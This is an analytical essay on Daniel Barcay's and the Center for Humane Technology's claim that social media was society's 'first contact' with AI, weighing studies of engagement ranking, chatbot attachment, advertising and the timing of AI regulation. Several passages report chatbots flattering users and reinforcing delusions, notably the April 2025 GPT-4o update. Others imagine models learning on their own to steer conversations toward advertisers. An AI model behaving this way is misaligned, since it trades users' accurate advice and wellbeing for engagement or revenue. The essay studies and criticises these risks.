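# Daniel Barcay on social media as "first contact" with AI, and its lessons for AI policy

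## What "first contact" means and where the idea came from

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a nonprofit organisation in San Francisco, describes social media as society's "first contact" with artificial intelligence (AI). In science fiction, the phrase usually means the first meeting between humans and an alien intelligence. CHT uses it for the period when software that learns from data, a form of AI, began to choose what billions of people saw each day on Facebook, YouTube, Instagram and similar services. In CHT's view, society handled that encounter badly. The second encounter is with generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video and includes chatbots. Daniel Barcay, who became CHT's executive director in 2024, uses the comparison to argue for a different policy this time.

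Tristan Harris, Aza Raskin and Randima Fernando founded the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) in 2018. It became widely known through *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary about the harms of social media. Barcay came to CHT from engineering. According to CHT's biography, *Daniel Barcay*, he started at Google, where he helped build Google Earth and the location-sharing service Latitude and researched machine learning. He was later chief technology officer of the investment firm Thiel Macro, where he worked on models that predict market movements, and then a product vice president at Planet Labs, which photographs the Earth daily by satellite. The Org's career profile, *Daniel Barcay*, dates his start as executive director to March 2024. Julie Guirado, previously the chief operating officer, now holds the post, according to CHT's *Julie Guirado*.

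CHT's thinking starts from the attention economy, in which companies compete for people's time and earn money from it, mainly through advertising. Harris encountered this market as the founder of a start-up called Apture, as he recounts in The Diary Of A CEO's podcast interview *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025). Apture made a widget that let readers look something up without leaving the page. Harris saw it as a way to help readers, but the news publishers who used it cared only whether it increased the time people spent on their sites, because more attention meant more revenue. Google then bought Apture, and Harris joined the Gmail team, where an engineer casually asked why the phone shouldn't buzz for every new email. In 2013 Harris wrote a slide deck of more than 130 pages on Google's responsibility for people's attention and sent it to about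 50 friends. By the end of the next day, some 500 colleagues had it open at once.

Nobody in these stories wanted to hurt anyone. The publishers and the engineer each had a measure of success that seemed sensible, but pursuing it took the product in a direction its makers had not chosen. Social media companies wrote similar measures into software.

### How a feed ranks posts

A recommender system is software that predicts how a user will react to each item and orders a feed by those predictions. When someone opens an app, the system first gathers posts from friends, from accounts the person follows, and often from strangers. For each post, a statistical model estimates the chance that the user will like it, comment on it, share it or watch it to the end. The model bases these estimates on records of how the user and people with similar habits have behaved. The system then multiplies each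 chance by a weight, which sets how much that reaction counts, and adds up the results. The post with the highest total appears first. The system records what the user does next, and the company retrains the model with the new data included.

If the weights favour reactions that keep people active on the service, the result is engagement optimisation, which means choosing what a product shows or says to increase clicks, replies, time spent or return visits. Suppose, for example, that a company gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 15 and a share 30, and the system has two posts to rank for one user.

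| Post | Like (weight 1) | Comment (weight 15) | Share (weight 30) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.005 × 15 = 0.075 | 0.002 × 30 = 0.06 | 0.235 |
| Angry | 0.04 × 1 = 0.04 | 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 | 0.006 × 30 = 0.18 | 0.52 |

The angry post ranks first, with more than twice the calm post's score, even though about 100 in a thousand such users would like the calm post and only 40 the angry one. The order depends on the weights as much as on the audience. If a comment has weight *w* and a share has twice that weight, the calm post scores 0.10 + 0.009*w* and the angry post scores 0.04 + 0.032*w*, so the angry post ranks first once *w* passes about 2.6.

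Neither the model nor the formula contains a term for anger. An engineer could set these weights because comments and shares bring people back to the app, without ever thinking about the tone of the posts. Real feeds use many more signals, including some that push a post down, such as a user's request to see less of something. So the example illustrates a mechanism but doesn't measure how strong the effect is on any actual service.

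Harris describes the same process in more heated terms. In The Diary Of A CEO interview, he says that a swipe on TikTok sets off a supercomputer "pointed at your brainstem". He says the computer uses what some three billion other people have watched to predict which video is most likely to keep the user scrolling.

### From "The AI Dilemma" to "misaligned AI"

The phrase comes from "The AI Dilemma", a talk Harris and Raskin gave in 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4. They opened with three rules of technology. The first is that a new technology creates a new class of responsibilities. Their example is the right to privacy, which the American lawyer Louis Brandeis had to work out almost from nothing after mass-produced cameras went on sale. The second is that a technology that confers power starts a race. The third is that a race without coordination ends in tragedy, because no single competitor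 can stop it.

Their example was social media, which Harris called humanity's first contact with AI. To help people remember the difference between the two contacts, Raskin said the first was with "curation AI", which selects among things people have made, and the second is with "creation AI", which makes things itself. Harris said the software of the first contact was simple but still enough to produce information overload, addiction, the sexualisation of children, polarisation, fake news and a breakdown of democracy. That is a lot to blame on one technology, and in the talk Harris gave no evidence for most of it. He said the engineers had meant only to "maximize for engagement", which had seemed harmless.

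Harris concluded that "humanity lost", and much of the talk explains why. He argued that each social media company had to hold users' attention at least as well as its rivals, and that describing social media by its benefits, or even by familiar complaints such as addiction and disinformation, distracted people from this competition. He granted that social media did give everyone a voice, connect friends and help small businesses find customers. Raskin added that treating addiction, disinformation and mental health as separate problems means "playing whack-a-mole", because the same competition keeps producing all of them.

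By the time the harms were plain, journalism, elections and teenagers' social lives all depended on the platforms. The two speakers called this entanglement, and Harris said it is why social media is now so hard to regulate. They dated the second contact to GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, and said they aimed to act before generative AI became entangled in the same way. They set aside the scenario that worries many AI researchers most, in which a system improves itself until it surpasses humans and escapes their control, though they called it a real concern.

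Harris has since moved the comparison closer to that scenario. In a November 2025 interview on The Diary Of A CEO, he described the feed as "a narrow misaligned AI that went rogue". "Narrow" means that the system does a single task, and "misaligned" is AI safety researchers' term for a system whose objective differs from what people want. Harris had spoken of a "misalignment problem with social media" in 2023, but the comparison now rests on that idea. In this version, feeds are an early, crude example of the failure that researchers fear from far more capable systems. He suggests people missed this because everyone called it social media and not AI.

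"Misaligned" fits the ranking example well, but "went rogue" does not, because a feed that puts the angry post on top is doing what its weights require. Harris makes the same point in the same interview when he calls addiction, loneliness and polarisation "success cases of maximizing for engagement". The difference matters for policy because, if the software had escaped its makers' control, the remedy would mainly be better engineering. If it did what the company's measure of success required, someone has to change that measure or the business that depends on it.

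### The argument in steps

Stripped of its imagery, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Social media companies gave their feeds a simple objective, which was to raise engagement.
2. The software was a powerful optimiser. It drew on the behaviour of billions of people and adjusted what each of them saw.
3. Serious harms followed that nobody had intended.
4. Companies are now building generative AI, a stronger technology, under similar incentives.
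5. So society should expect new harms that nobody intends, and probably larger ones, unless the incentives change first.

The argument is an analogy from a single case, so it is no stronger than the similarity between feeds and chatbots. The first two premises are the safest, though "simple" leaves out the many signals in a real feed. The third includes a causal claim that researchers still disagree about. The fourth depends on how AI companies make money.

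Calling the harms of social media "unintended" does not mean that nobody could have foreseen them, and the comparison with AI depends on that distinction. Harris said in 2023 that the people at YouTube did not know their recommendations would lead viewers into what he called "micro cults", yet he also says that he could see the damage coming in 2013. If nobody could have foreseen the harms, we would learn little from social media beyond general caution. But if a well-placed observer could predict them from the business model, then a government can do the same with AI, and do it early.

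Harris takes the second view in its strongest form, and he probably overstates it. In a television interview, he says, "If you know the incentive you can predict the outcome" (transcript from Learning Library's *Incentives, AI, and the Future of Humane Tech*).

Television stations sold attention to advertisers for decades without a system that could tailor each minute to each viewer, so the incentive to sell attention can't alone explain everything that Harris blames on feeds. The power of the optimiser must also be part of the explanation, along with law, competition and what users want. A company's incentives are a much better guide to the direction it will take than to how far it will go.

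The sociologist Mark Carrigan raises a different objection in *Tristan Harris on the AI Dilemma*. He found it "rather impressive" that the founders could discuss a race between companies without discussing the political economy of the technology sector, though he still saw value in the talk, particularly in its attention to intimacy as a turning point. Carrigan's criticism is brief, but the omission matters because it makes the race look like a coordination failure among well-meaning engineers, which they might fix by agreement. Investors, market power and the profits that go to the winners give some competitors good reason to refuse any agreement. Harris partly addresses this later, in the Learning Library transcript, where he says that the social media companies' goal was market dominance.

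"First" is also used loosely, though the argument depends little on whether feeds strictly came first. Banks were scoring borrowers and email providers were filtering spam with statistical software before ranked feeds became common. Feeds stood out for their reach and for their effect on how people saw the news and one another.

### Barcay's use of the comparison

Barcay inherited the idea, and his published words on it are fewer and milder than Harris's. Harvest Series' *From Social Media to AI* (2025), a 44-minute podcast interview with Rose Claverie, has a chapter headed "Social media as humanity's first AI contact". The heading is the programme's wording. The chapter lasts little more than a minute and probably serves as a transition, since it comes after chapters on social media's design flaws and the attention economy and before a long stretch on AI companions, flattery and legal liability.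 A later chapter discusses another precedent, financial flash crashes, which are sudden market falls in which automated trading can play a part.

Project Liberty's *AI's shift to the intimacy economy* (2025), a newsletter from an advocacy group whose alliance includes CHT, quotes Barcay directly: "With AI, we had this feeling of it was happening again." In the newsletter's account, "it" was the optimism. In 2011 people pointed to the Arab Spring as proof that social media would spread power more widely, and Barack Obama held a town hall on Twitter. That enthusiasm hid what the companies were optimising for, and Barcay believes enthusiasm for AI risks a similar mistake.

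RNZ's *Why now's the time to put up guardrails around AI* (2025), the New Zealand broadcaster's introduction to another interview, likewise reports that AI gives Barcay a sense of déjà vu. It also blames social media for "the most anxious and depressed generation we've ever seen". That sentence is RNZ's wording and closely resembles one of Harris's, so it is poor evidence of whether Barcay would make so strong a claim. In the quoted remark, he says only that he recognises a pattern and worries that people will again notice it too late.

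Barcay's interviews draw three lessons for AI policy from the comparison:

- Companies should not carry the incentives of the attention economy over into AI products, where the contest for people's time could become a contest for their emotional attachment.
- Governments and the public should act while the products and business models can still change, because a technology is much harder to shape once people and companies depend on it.
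- Society should not rely on AI companies to restrain themselves, and the law should make them bear the cost of the harm their products cause.

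## Does the comparison with chatbots hold?

Barcay's first lesson depends on his claim that AI companies are starting to compete for attachment, as social media companies competed for attention. In the Project Liberty interview, he described an AI product that feels like "the best confidant and deepest friend" and predicted that people will choose the product that "just gets you". In *Echo Chambers of One*, a Center for Humane Technology podcast episode with MIT researchers Pattie Maes and Pat Pataranutaporn, he called this competition a "race for our affection and even our intimacy".

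The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) calls the result the attachment economy, a market in which AI products compete for users' emotional bonds. According to its *Welcome to the Attachment Economy* (2026), social media turned people's focus into a commodity, and AI is now doing the same to their "capacity for human connection and bonding". Others have described similar ideas. *Fasten your seatbelt* (Søgaard, Lehmann and colleagues, 2023) warned Danish newspaper readers of "intimacy capitalism", using the example of people who grieved when their companion chatbot, Replika, changed after an update. *The AI-mediated intimacy economy* (Bozdağ, 2025) described a market in which people exchange emotional data for services that suit their psychological needs.

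### How a chatbot could learn to please

A chatbot has to know a lot about people before it can seem to understand them. Barcay argues in *AI Is Capturing Interiority* (2025) that the AI labs are therefore competing to learn their users' worries, hopes and relationships. His example is ChatGPT's memory feature, which draws on a user's past conversations. Maes pointed out on the podcast that memory also discourages people from switching, since a rival product would have to start from nothing. What a chatbot knows about its users may keep them from leaving, as having friends on a social network often does.

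In Barcay's account, chatbots can become manipulative because of how they are trained, not because they know the user. Companies use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the company adjusts the model to give more answers like the ones they rated highly. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to candid advice 70 times in 100 and to agreeable advice 80 times in 100. Training on those ratings pushes the model towards agreement, even if the candid advice was better and nobody at the company wanted flattery. The result is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Barcay worries even more about training on how long people keep engaging, which would give chatbots the same measure of success as social media feeds.

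Something close to this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Barcay recalls that the new version praised banal questions as deep philosophy and reinforced psychotic beliefs. OpenAI withdrew it within days. It later explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

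OpenAI's flattery episode is the closest match to a ranked feed among Barcay's examples. OpenAI treated a thumbs-up as a sign of a good answer, much as a social media company treats a comment as a sign of interest, and both turned out to be poor measures. He calls the episode "the logical outcome of training on human desires". But it ended differently, because users noticed the flattery at once and OpenAI had a commercial reason to remove it, since blatant flattery makes a poor product. Milder sycophancy probably won't be corrected this way, since many people may enjoy it.

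Barcay compares the danger to the one faced by monarchs and chief executives whose advisers hide bad news from them. Their ignorance is a bigger problem than their vanity, and a chatbot could put anyone in the same position. Maes foresees "bubbles of one", in which a person and an agreeable chatbot drift towards a view of the world that nobody else shares.

### Experiments on feeds

The comparison is a poor warning if engagement ranking did little harm, however similar the two technologies are. Barcay told Maes and Pataranutaporn that social media algorithms "pushed out the most outrageous content they could find", and that people are now more polarised, more outraged and more dependent as a result. Researchers have better evidence of what ranking selects than of how it affects people.

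*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of Twitter, now X, for 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking picked for each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants judged all the tweets in random order.

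The ranked tweets expressed more anger than those in the newest-first feed, by 0.47 standard deviations. A standard deviation here measures how much tweets in the newest-first feed typically differ. Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and readers felt slightly worse about their political opponents after reading them, by 0.17.

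People liked the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the newest-first feed. Barcay describes such conflicts as the difference between "what I want and what I want to want". But when Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by what users said they wanted, the hostility that disappeared was mostly aimed at the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People would therefore choose some of the anger in their feeds even on reflection, and a company couldn't remove it just by asking users what they want.

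In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) looked for lasting effects during the 2020 US election. They moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from ranked feeds to newest-first ones and followed them for three months. These users spent much less time on both services. They saw more political and more untrustworthy content, though on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. Their hostility to the other party, their political knowledge and how far apart they stood on the issues did not change significantly.

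This is awkward for CHT, because if ranking had been driving Americans apart, three months without it might have brought them at least a little closer. One possible explanation, from Milli and colleagues, is that ranking also changes what people post. When an experiment changes only a few users' feeds, everyone else keeps writing for the algorithm.

Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* raises another possibility, that the ranked feeds had already influenced users before the experiment began. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found some support for this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023 they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to either a ranked or a newest-first feed for seven weeks. People who switched to the ranked feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions, but those who switched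 away from it did not move back. The University of St.Gallen, where Hodler works, explains that users kept following accounts after the algorithm was turned off. But only opinions on current issues shifted, and the researchers found no effect on which party people identified with.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the content of the feed more directly in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). Their experiment, which *Science* published in 2025, involved 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices, and classed a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Participants first used X normally for three days. For the next week, a browser extension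 moved hostile posts lower in some participants' feeds and added extra ones to others', while control groups kept their ordinary feeds.

| Change compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, during use | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the week | +2.11 | −2.48 |
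| Anger, during use | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, during use | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Participants rated their warmth and emotions from 0 to 100. The effects on anger and sadness had faded by the final survey. Warmth changed by a little over 2 points in one week, which Piccardi and colleagues equate with about three years of rising hostility between America's parties. But the range of uncertainty for that change almost reaches zero, and the final survey came only a day after the experiment ended.

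The findings on engagement fit Barcay's account less well. Hostile posts drew no more engagement than other political posts, and moving them down the feed did not measurably change how much people used X. Political posts did draw more engagement than non-political ones, so a feed that ranks by engagement probably still spreads hostile posts along with other political posts. But if a company can reduce the hostility at little cost, its business model constrains it less than CHT suggests.

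The experiments support a modest version of the premise. Engagement ranking favours angry and partisan posts, and such posts make people feel slightly worse about their opponents. Barcay's claim that the technologies of the attention economy "fractured our polities" is much stronger than these findings support.

### The dispute over mental health

RNZ's charge that social media made a generation anxious and depressed rests on a different kind of evidence. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known case for this in *The Anxious Generation* (2024), arguing that teenagers' mental health worsened in the early 2010s because smartphones and social media had taken over their childhoods. The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing the book in *Nature*, replied that most studies have found only small or mixed correlations, and that some teenagers may use social media more because they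 are already struggling.

Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin came closer to isolating a cause in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022). They compared students' mental health as Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, and found that it worsened slightly after Facebook arrived. They suspected that students were comparing themselves unfavourably with their peers. Facebook did not introduce its News Feed until September 2006, so a recommender system probably didn't cause the decline. Even if social media did make a generation anxious, this is a problem for CHT, which blames the software that chose the posts in its "first contact" argument.

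### Loneliness and the "moral panic" objection

Maes and Pataranutaporn told Barcay about two studies they had designed with OpenAI. In one, OpenAI analysed some 40 million ChatGPT conversations and found that only a very small percentage of people talked to the chatbot as if it were a lover or closest friend. Maes expected the share to be much higher on companionship services such as Replika and Character.AI.

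The other was a randomised trial with about 1,000 people. The researchers compared ordinary text chat with two voices, one polite and neutral, the other flirtatious and more engaging. Pataranutaporn said that people who used the chatbot for shorter periods became less lonely, that the benefit faded with longer use, and that the heaviest users became lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it.

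The trial can't establish that heavy use makes people lonely. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random, but participants decided how long to talk, and lonely people may well have talked longer. Odgers raised the same difficulty about teenagers and social media, and Maes told Barcay that cause and effect may go both ways. A trial that set a daily time limit for a random half of its participants would give stronger evidence.

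Some chatbot users have developed delusions, which newspapers have called "AI psychosis". Critics of the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) doubt that the problem is widespread. CHT's *The Attachment Economy Is Here. We're Not Ready* reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, dismissed the alarm as a "moral panic". One can reasonably argue that when enormous numbers of people use a product, some will have a breakdown while using it, whatever the product does, and that the most shocking stories don't show how common such cases are.

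The Center for Humane Technology's reply relies on researcher Zak Stein, who thinks the headlines distract from a larger, less visible harm. Stein argues that many people are coming to prefer intimacy with machines to intimacy with friends, partners or parents, without becoming ill enough for a diagnosis. He answers the objection that children have always loved teddy bears by saying that a teddy bear never tries to persuade a child that it is real. He also suggests that spending long hours trying to infer the thoughts of something that has no mind could bring on psychosis-like states in people with no history of them. The Center presents this last idea as a hypothesis, and it still needs testing.

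Neither side knows how often chatbots harm people, which is the number that would settle the matter. OpenAI's finding that few people treat ChatGPT as a lover or closest friend gives Sacks some support, but even one in a thousand of 100 million users would be 100,000 people. Stein is collecting accounts from people who believe a chatbot harmed them or someone close to them. These accounts can show what the harm looks like and perhaps how it develops, but not how often it happens, because people who weren't harmed have no reason to write in.

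### Where chatbots differ from feeds

A feed shows people things they never asked for, while a chatbot mostly answers requests. Chatbot users therefore have more control, though perhaps less than they think. Pataranutaporn described an experiment in which researchers told some people that a chatbot cared about them, others that it was manipulative, and a third group that it was only computer code. Everyone then talked to the same model. People's expectations changed how they spoke to it, and that changed how it replied. A user looking for reassurance can unknowingly prompt a chatbot to provide it.

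Chatbot answers also don't spread as posts do. Milli and colleagues suspect that ranking made social media angrier partly by teaching people what to post. If so, private conversations lack one of the main ways feeds could do harm. But nobody else sees a private conversation, so other people can't correct a false answer as they might a false post on a public feed. And a company can still change the behaviour of every copy of its chatbot at once, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

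Chatbots also help people write, study, program and get advice, so heavy-handed limits would hurt users more than a duller feed would. Design can sometimes increase the benefit and reduce the risk together. In another of Pataranutaporn's experiments, people judged whether statements were true or false. They did better with an AI that asked them questions than with one that always gave them the correct answer. Barcay doubts whether such a product could win customers from one that is easier to use.

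The biggest difference between social media and chatbots, at least until 2026, was how the companies earned their money. A chatbot subscriber who pays a flat monthly fee brings in no more by chatting for four hours than for one, and costs more to serve. The company wants that person to renew, but has no direct reason to want longer sessions. Maes cautioned that subscriptions don't remove the problem, because companies also want users' data and want to make it hard to leave. Still, the incentive to prolong use is more direct for a feed funded by advertising, which earns more with almost every extra minute.

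Advertising narrows this gap. In *Advertising is Coming to AI. It's Going to Be a Disaster*, Barcay (2025) imagined a 22-year-old who asks a chatbot how to impress at a job interview and is told to start with her clothes. She can't tell whether that is good advice or whether fashion retailers pay more than career coaches. Barcay worries more that nobody would have to program the bias. If a company trains a model to raise advertising revenue, the model can learn by trial and error which turns in a conversation lead to a sale.

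Less than two months after that article, OpenAI announced that it would test ads on its free and $8-a-month plans in the United States. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026), the company promised to label the ads clearly and keep them separate from the chatbot's answers. In 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called combining advertising with AI "uniquely unsettling". The Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* notes that the tests were live by early February, probably because most people don't pay for a chatbot and many never will. Google held back at that point, and Project Liberty quoted one of its vice presidents, Dan Taylor, as saying that the Gemini app had no ads and no current plans for them.

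A labelled ad beside an answer resembles the sponsored links that search pages have shown for more than twenty years, and is very different from the hidden persuasion in Barcay's example. But it gives OpenAI a reason to want free users to come back more often and stay longer, which is the incentive Barcay blames for what happened to social media.

R Street Institute's *Limiting Advertising on AI Platforms Would Be a Mistake* takes the other side, arguing that advertising is why people can use services such as Google Search and Instagram for free. Barcay does not say in his article who would pay for the free users instead. A narrower rule might meet both concerns by allowing labelled ads but forbidding companies to train a model on advertising revenue or let advertisers influence its answers. Regulators could enforce such a rule only if they knew what each company trains its models to achieve,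 and Barcay does ask for "transparency about what signals AI systems are being optimized for".

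## Acting before the technology is entrenched

Barcay's second lesson is about timing. A ban on training chatbots to raise advertising revenue, for example, would be easier to pass before any company depended on that revenue. In an interview that Project Liberty published on 28 October 2025, he called the incentives and business models behind chatbots "malleable" and, in the newsletter's paraphrase, expected them to stay that way for another 12 to 18 months. Counted from publication, that period ends between late October 2026 and late April 2027. By early December 2026, the earlier date had passed.

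The newsletter gives no calculation for these numbers and no way to tell when the time has run out, so they are probably a guess about pace. They can still be roughly checked by examining which processes make a technology hard to change and how far each had gone by the end of 2026.

### How a product becomes hard to change

Users' habits are one obstacle. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind the flattery episode, with a newer one. People who had grown attached to the old model protested, and OpenAI restored it within days. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a European Policy Centre paper (Goutbeek, 2026), compares this with Replika, whose maker restored erotic role play after users grieved over its removal. OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so users' attachment only delayed the change. But a legislator who wanted to ban a popular feature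 would face similar protests from voters.

Revenue is a stronger obstacle, because it gives a company a reason to resist a change even when its users would welcome it. Meta earned 99% of its $164.5 billion revenue in 2024 from advertising. A law that sharply reduced the time people spend on Facebook and Instagram would threaten nearly all of that. Goutbeek wants the EU to ban paid influence inside chatbot answers while no major provider sells it, since nobody yet has income from it to defend. He expects the ban to be far harder to pass once investors have counted on that income.

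Maes told Barcay that users find it harder to leave a chatbot that has stored their personal data. That data also makes advertising more valuable. Goutbeek cites research in which empathetic replies made people more willing to share personal information, so a company that sells targeted ads has a reason to make its chatbot warmer. Browning (2026), a retired Texas judge, counts privacy among the serious risks of companion apps. A right to move one's chat history to a competitor would make leaving easier, but it would also give more companies access to intimate records.

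Lobbying also grows with the money at stake, and political parties can become divided over what to change. According to CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* (2023), about three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans thought in 2015 that technology companies had a positive effect on the United States. By 2018 most Republicans believed the platforms favoured liberal views. The parties came to want opposite reforms of the same law, with Democrats seeking more moderation of posts and Republicans less.

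Australia is an example of late regulation. Facebook opened to anyone aged 13 or over in September 2006. Australia's minimum age of 16 for social media accounts took effect in December 2025, more than 19 years later, and platforms had to close accounts that teenagers already used. The law professor Gaia Bernstein, in *We Are Rushing Into the Same Mistakes We Made With Social Media* (2025), says that age limits like this one met strong opposition because social media was by then central to teenage life and to the business of large companies. Australia's law shows that change is still possible after a technology is entrenched, but it keeps children away from the feeds without changing how posts are ranked for everyone else.

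### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge gave this problem its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is young but can't foresee its effects, and by the time they can see the effects, change has become slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have altered its design, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. Once people understood the pollution, too many other things depended on the car.

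If social media was a first contact with AI, the first half of the dilemma is somewhat weaker, because governments have already watched a related technology go wrong. Croy illustrates the general point with the electric car. Although it was a new technology in 1990, people could forecast its consequences far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast the petrol car's.

Past experience helps regulators foresee some kinds of risk better than others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, reviews some forty years of mostly environmental and safety regulation. In its account, governments did fairly well with new technologies that caused harm in familiar ways. A new type of engine, for example, still emits gases that chemists understand, and regulators did eventually clean up cars, though often after letting millions of dirty ones onto the road. Governments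 did worse where the harm depended on how people responded to a technology, as with the effect of smartphones and social media on teenagers. The article also lists artificial intelligence among the technologies that are too loosely defined to regulate as a single thing.

Chatbots belong partly in each group. The commercial incentive is familiar from social media, so "first contact" helps a government predict what companies will do. It helps much less in predicting what will happen to their users. A government can't tell from social media feeds how many people will become dependent on a chatbot, or whether they will be worse off than they would have been alone.

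Social media also casts doubt on the second half of Collingridge's dilemma, which assumes that a technology's effects become clear with time. Researchers still disagree about how feeds affected polarisation and mental health, partly because so many people had joined before anyone ran a good experiment. Waiting may therefore mean losing control and learning less than expected. This strengthens Barcay's case for acting early, but it also weakens his evidence, since social media is a poor guide to the next technology if researchers can't agree on what it did.

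Alexander Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and worked on technology policy in the Biden administration, thinks governments can act without settling all this. In Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Expert*, he says the experience of social media showed the danger of deciding it is too soon to regulate. Like Barcay, he wants policymakers to focus on incentives and accountability, and he is less concerned with rules for particular kinds of AI system.

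Collingridge had little faith in prediction, so he advised people to prefer decisions they could correct quickly and cheaply. A simple calculation shows why this helps. Suppose an early rule would prevent a harm but lose society 10 units of benefit. Waiting loses nothing if the harm never appears and 50 units if it does, including both the damage in the meantime and the extra expense of changing an established product. The early rule is then worth having if the chance of harm is above 10/50, or 20%. If the rule expires after two years unless legislators renew it, and this cuts its expected loss to 4 units, the threshold falls to 8%.

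Bernstein similarly suggests that age limits for AI companions could be temporary. Croy objects that nobody knows such costs when a technology is new, including the cost of keeping a decision reversible. That seems right, so the calculation can't show whether any actual rule is worthwhile. But it does suggest that the less legislators know, the more they should value an expiry date.

### The case against early rules

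The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that governments can identify AI's risks before people use it. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, adopts a scheme of four ways to govern a new technology. A government can analyse the risks in advance, restrict the technology as a precaution, make companies liable for damage afterwards, or build resilience, the capacity to deal with harm when it comes. Narayanan and Kapoor think the first two suit AI badly and liability suits it better, though courts may struggle to establish what caused an injury and fear of lawsuits can discourage useful products.

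Resilience involves preparing rather than waiting. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend early-warning systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They oppose requiring licences to build powerful AI, partly because this would concentrate the market. A large company can afford a licence whose cost would keep a start-up out, so early rules may protect the firms Barcay worries about.

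Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), draws a warning from the history of encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, the public would have missed out on benefits that few people foresaw at the time.

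Daniel Castro makes a similar argument in *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, published by the Center for Data Innovation in September 2026. He sees no empirical basis for estimating the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and objects to using such estimates to justify slowing the technology. He would focus instead on risks that researchers can measure, such as fraud and cyberattacks.

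An early law can also miss its target. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, largely missed AI companions. Goutbeek points out that they fall outside the Act's high-risk categories. The Act's additional duties for the most powerful models depend on how much computing power a model required, yet people formed intense attachments to older and weaker models. The Act does ban purposeful manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm, but a regulator would struggle to prove purpose when a chatbot learned to flatter through training, without an engineer telling it to.

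Much of this criticism does not undermine Barcay's proposals. Castro is writing about extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 essay is about criminals and hostile states misusing powerful models. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, the argument in their earlier essay does not extend to laws against harms that generative AI already causes. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of useful measures includes transparency requirements, which Barcay also wants.

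Researchers can measure attachment to chatbots, too. Goutbeek cites a randomised trial with 3,532 participants in which relationship-oriented AI increased emotional attachment. People assigned to use AI more often reported no improvement in well-being but a stronger desire to keep using it. This doesn't show that the AI harmed them, but it is the kind of evidence Castro asks for, and it avoids a weakness of the OpenAI trial, in which participants chose how long to talk.

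The AI Act's failure is harder for Barcay to answer. Its drafters acted early and had the example of social media, but their categories still left out AI companions. A law aimed directly at a company's incentives might remain effective longer than one that lists uses and computing thresholds, but so far there is little experience to show this.

### What happened after October 2025

Many American teenagers were already using AI companions before Barcay's 12 months began. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, 72% of those aged 13 to 17 had tried one. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites the same group's estimate that 52% used one at least a few times a month. Bernstein quotes both figures but describes companions as "not yet a mainstream part of youth culture", which is hard to accept. Adults were also adopting chatbots quickly. According to Goutbeek,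 more than 100 million Europeans used ChatGPT by April 2026.

Revenue changed more during the period. OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January 2026, less than three months after the interview appeared. Barcay's urgency on this point was justified, and if anything he allowed too much time.

Legislators acted too, though mostly on other problems. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to tell users they are talking to a machine when they might otherwise be misled, and to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. An early draft would have restricted unpredictable rewards, which keep people coming back much as a slot machine does. Legislators dropped that provision, the one closest to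 Barcay's concern.

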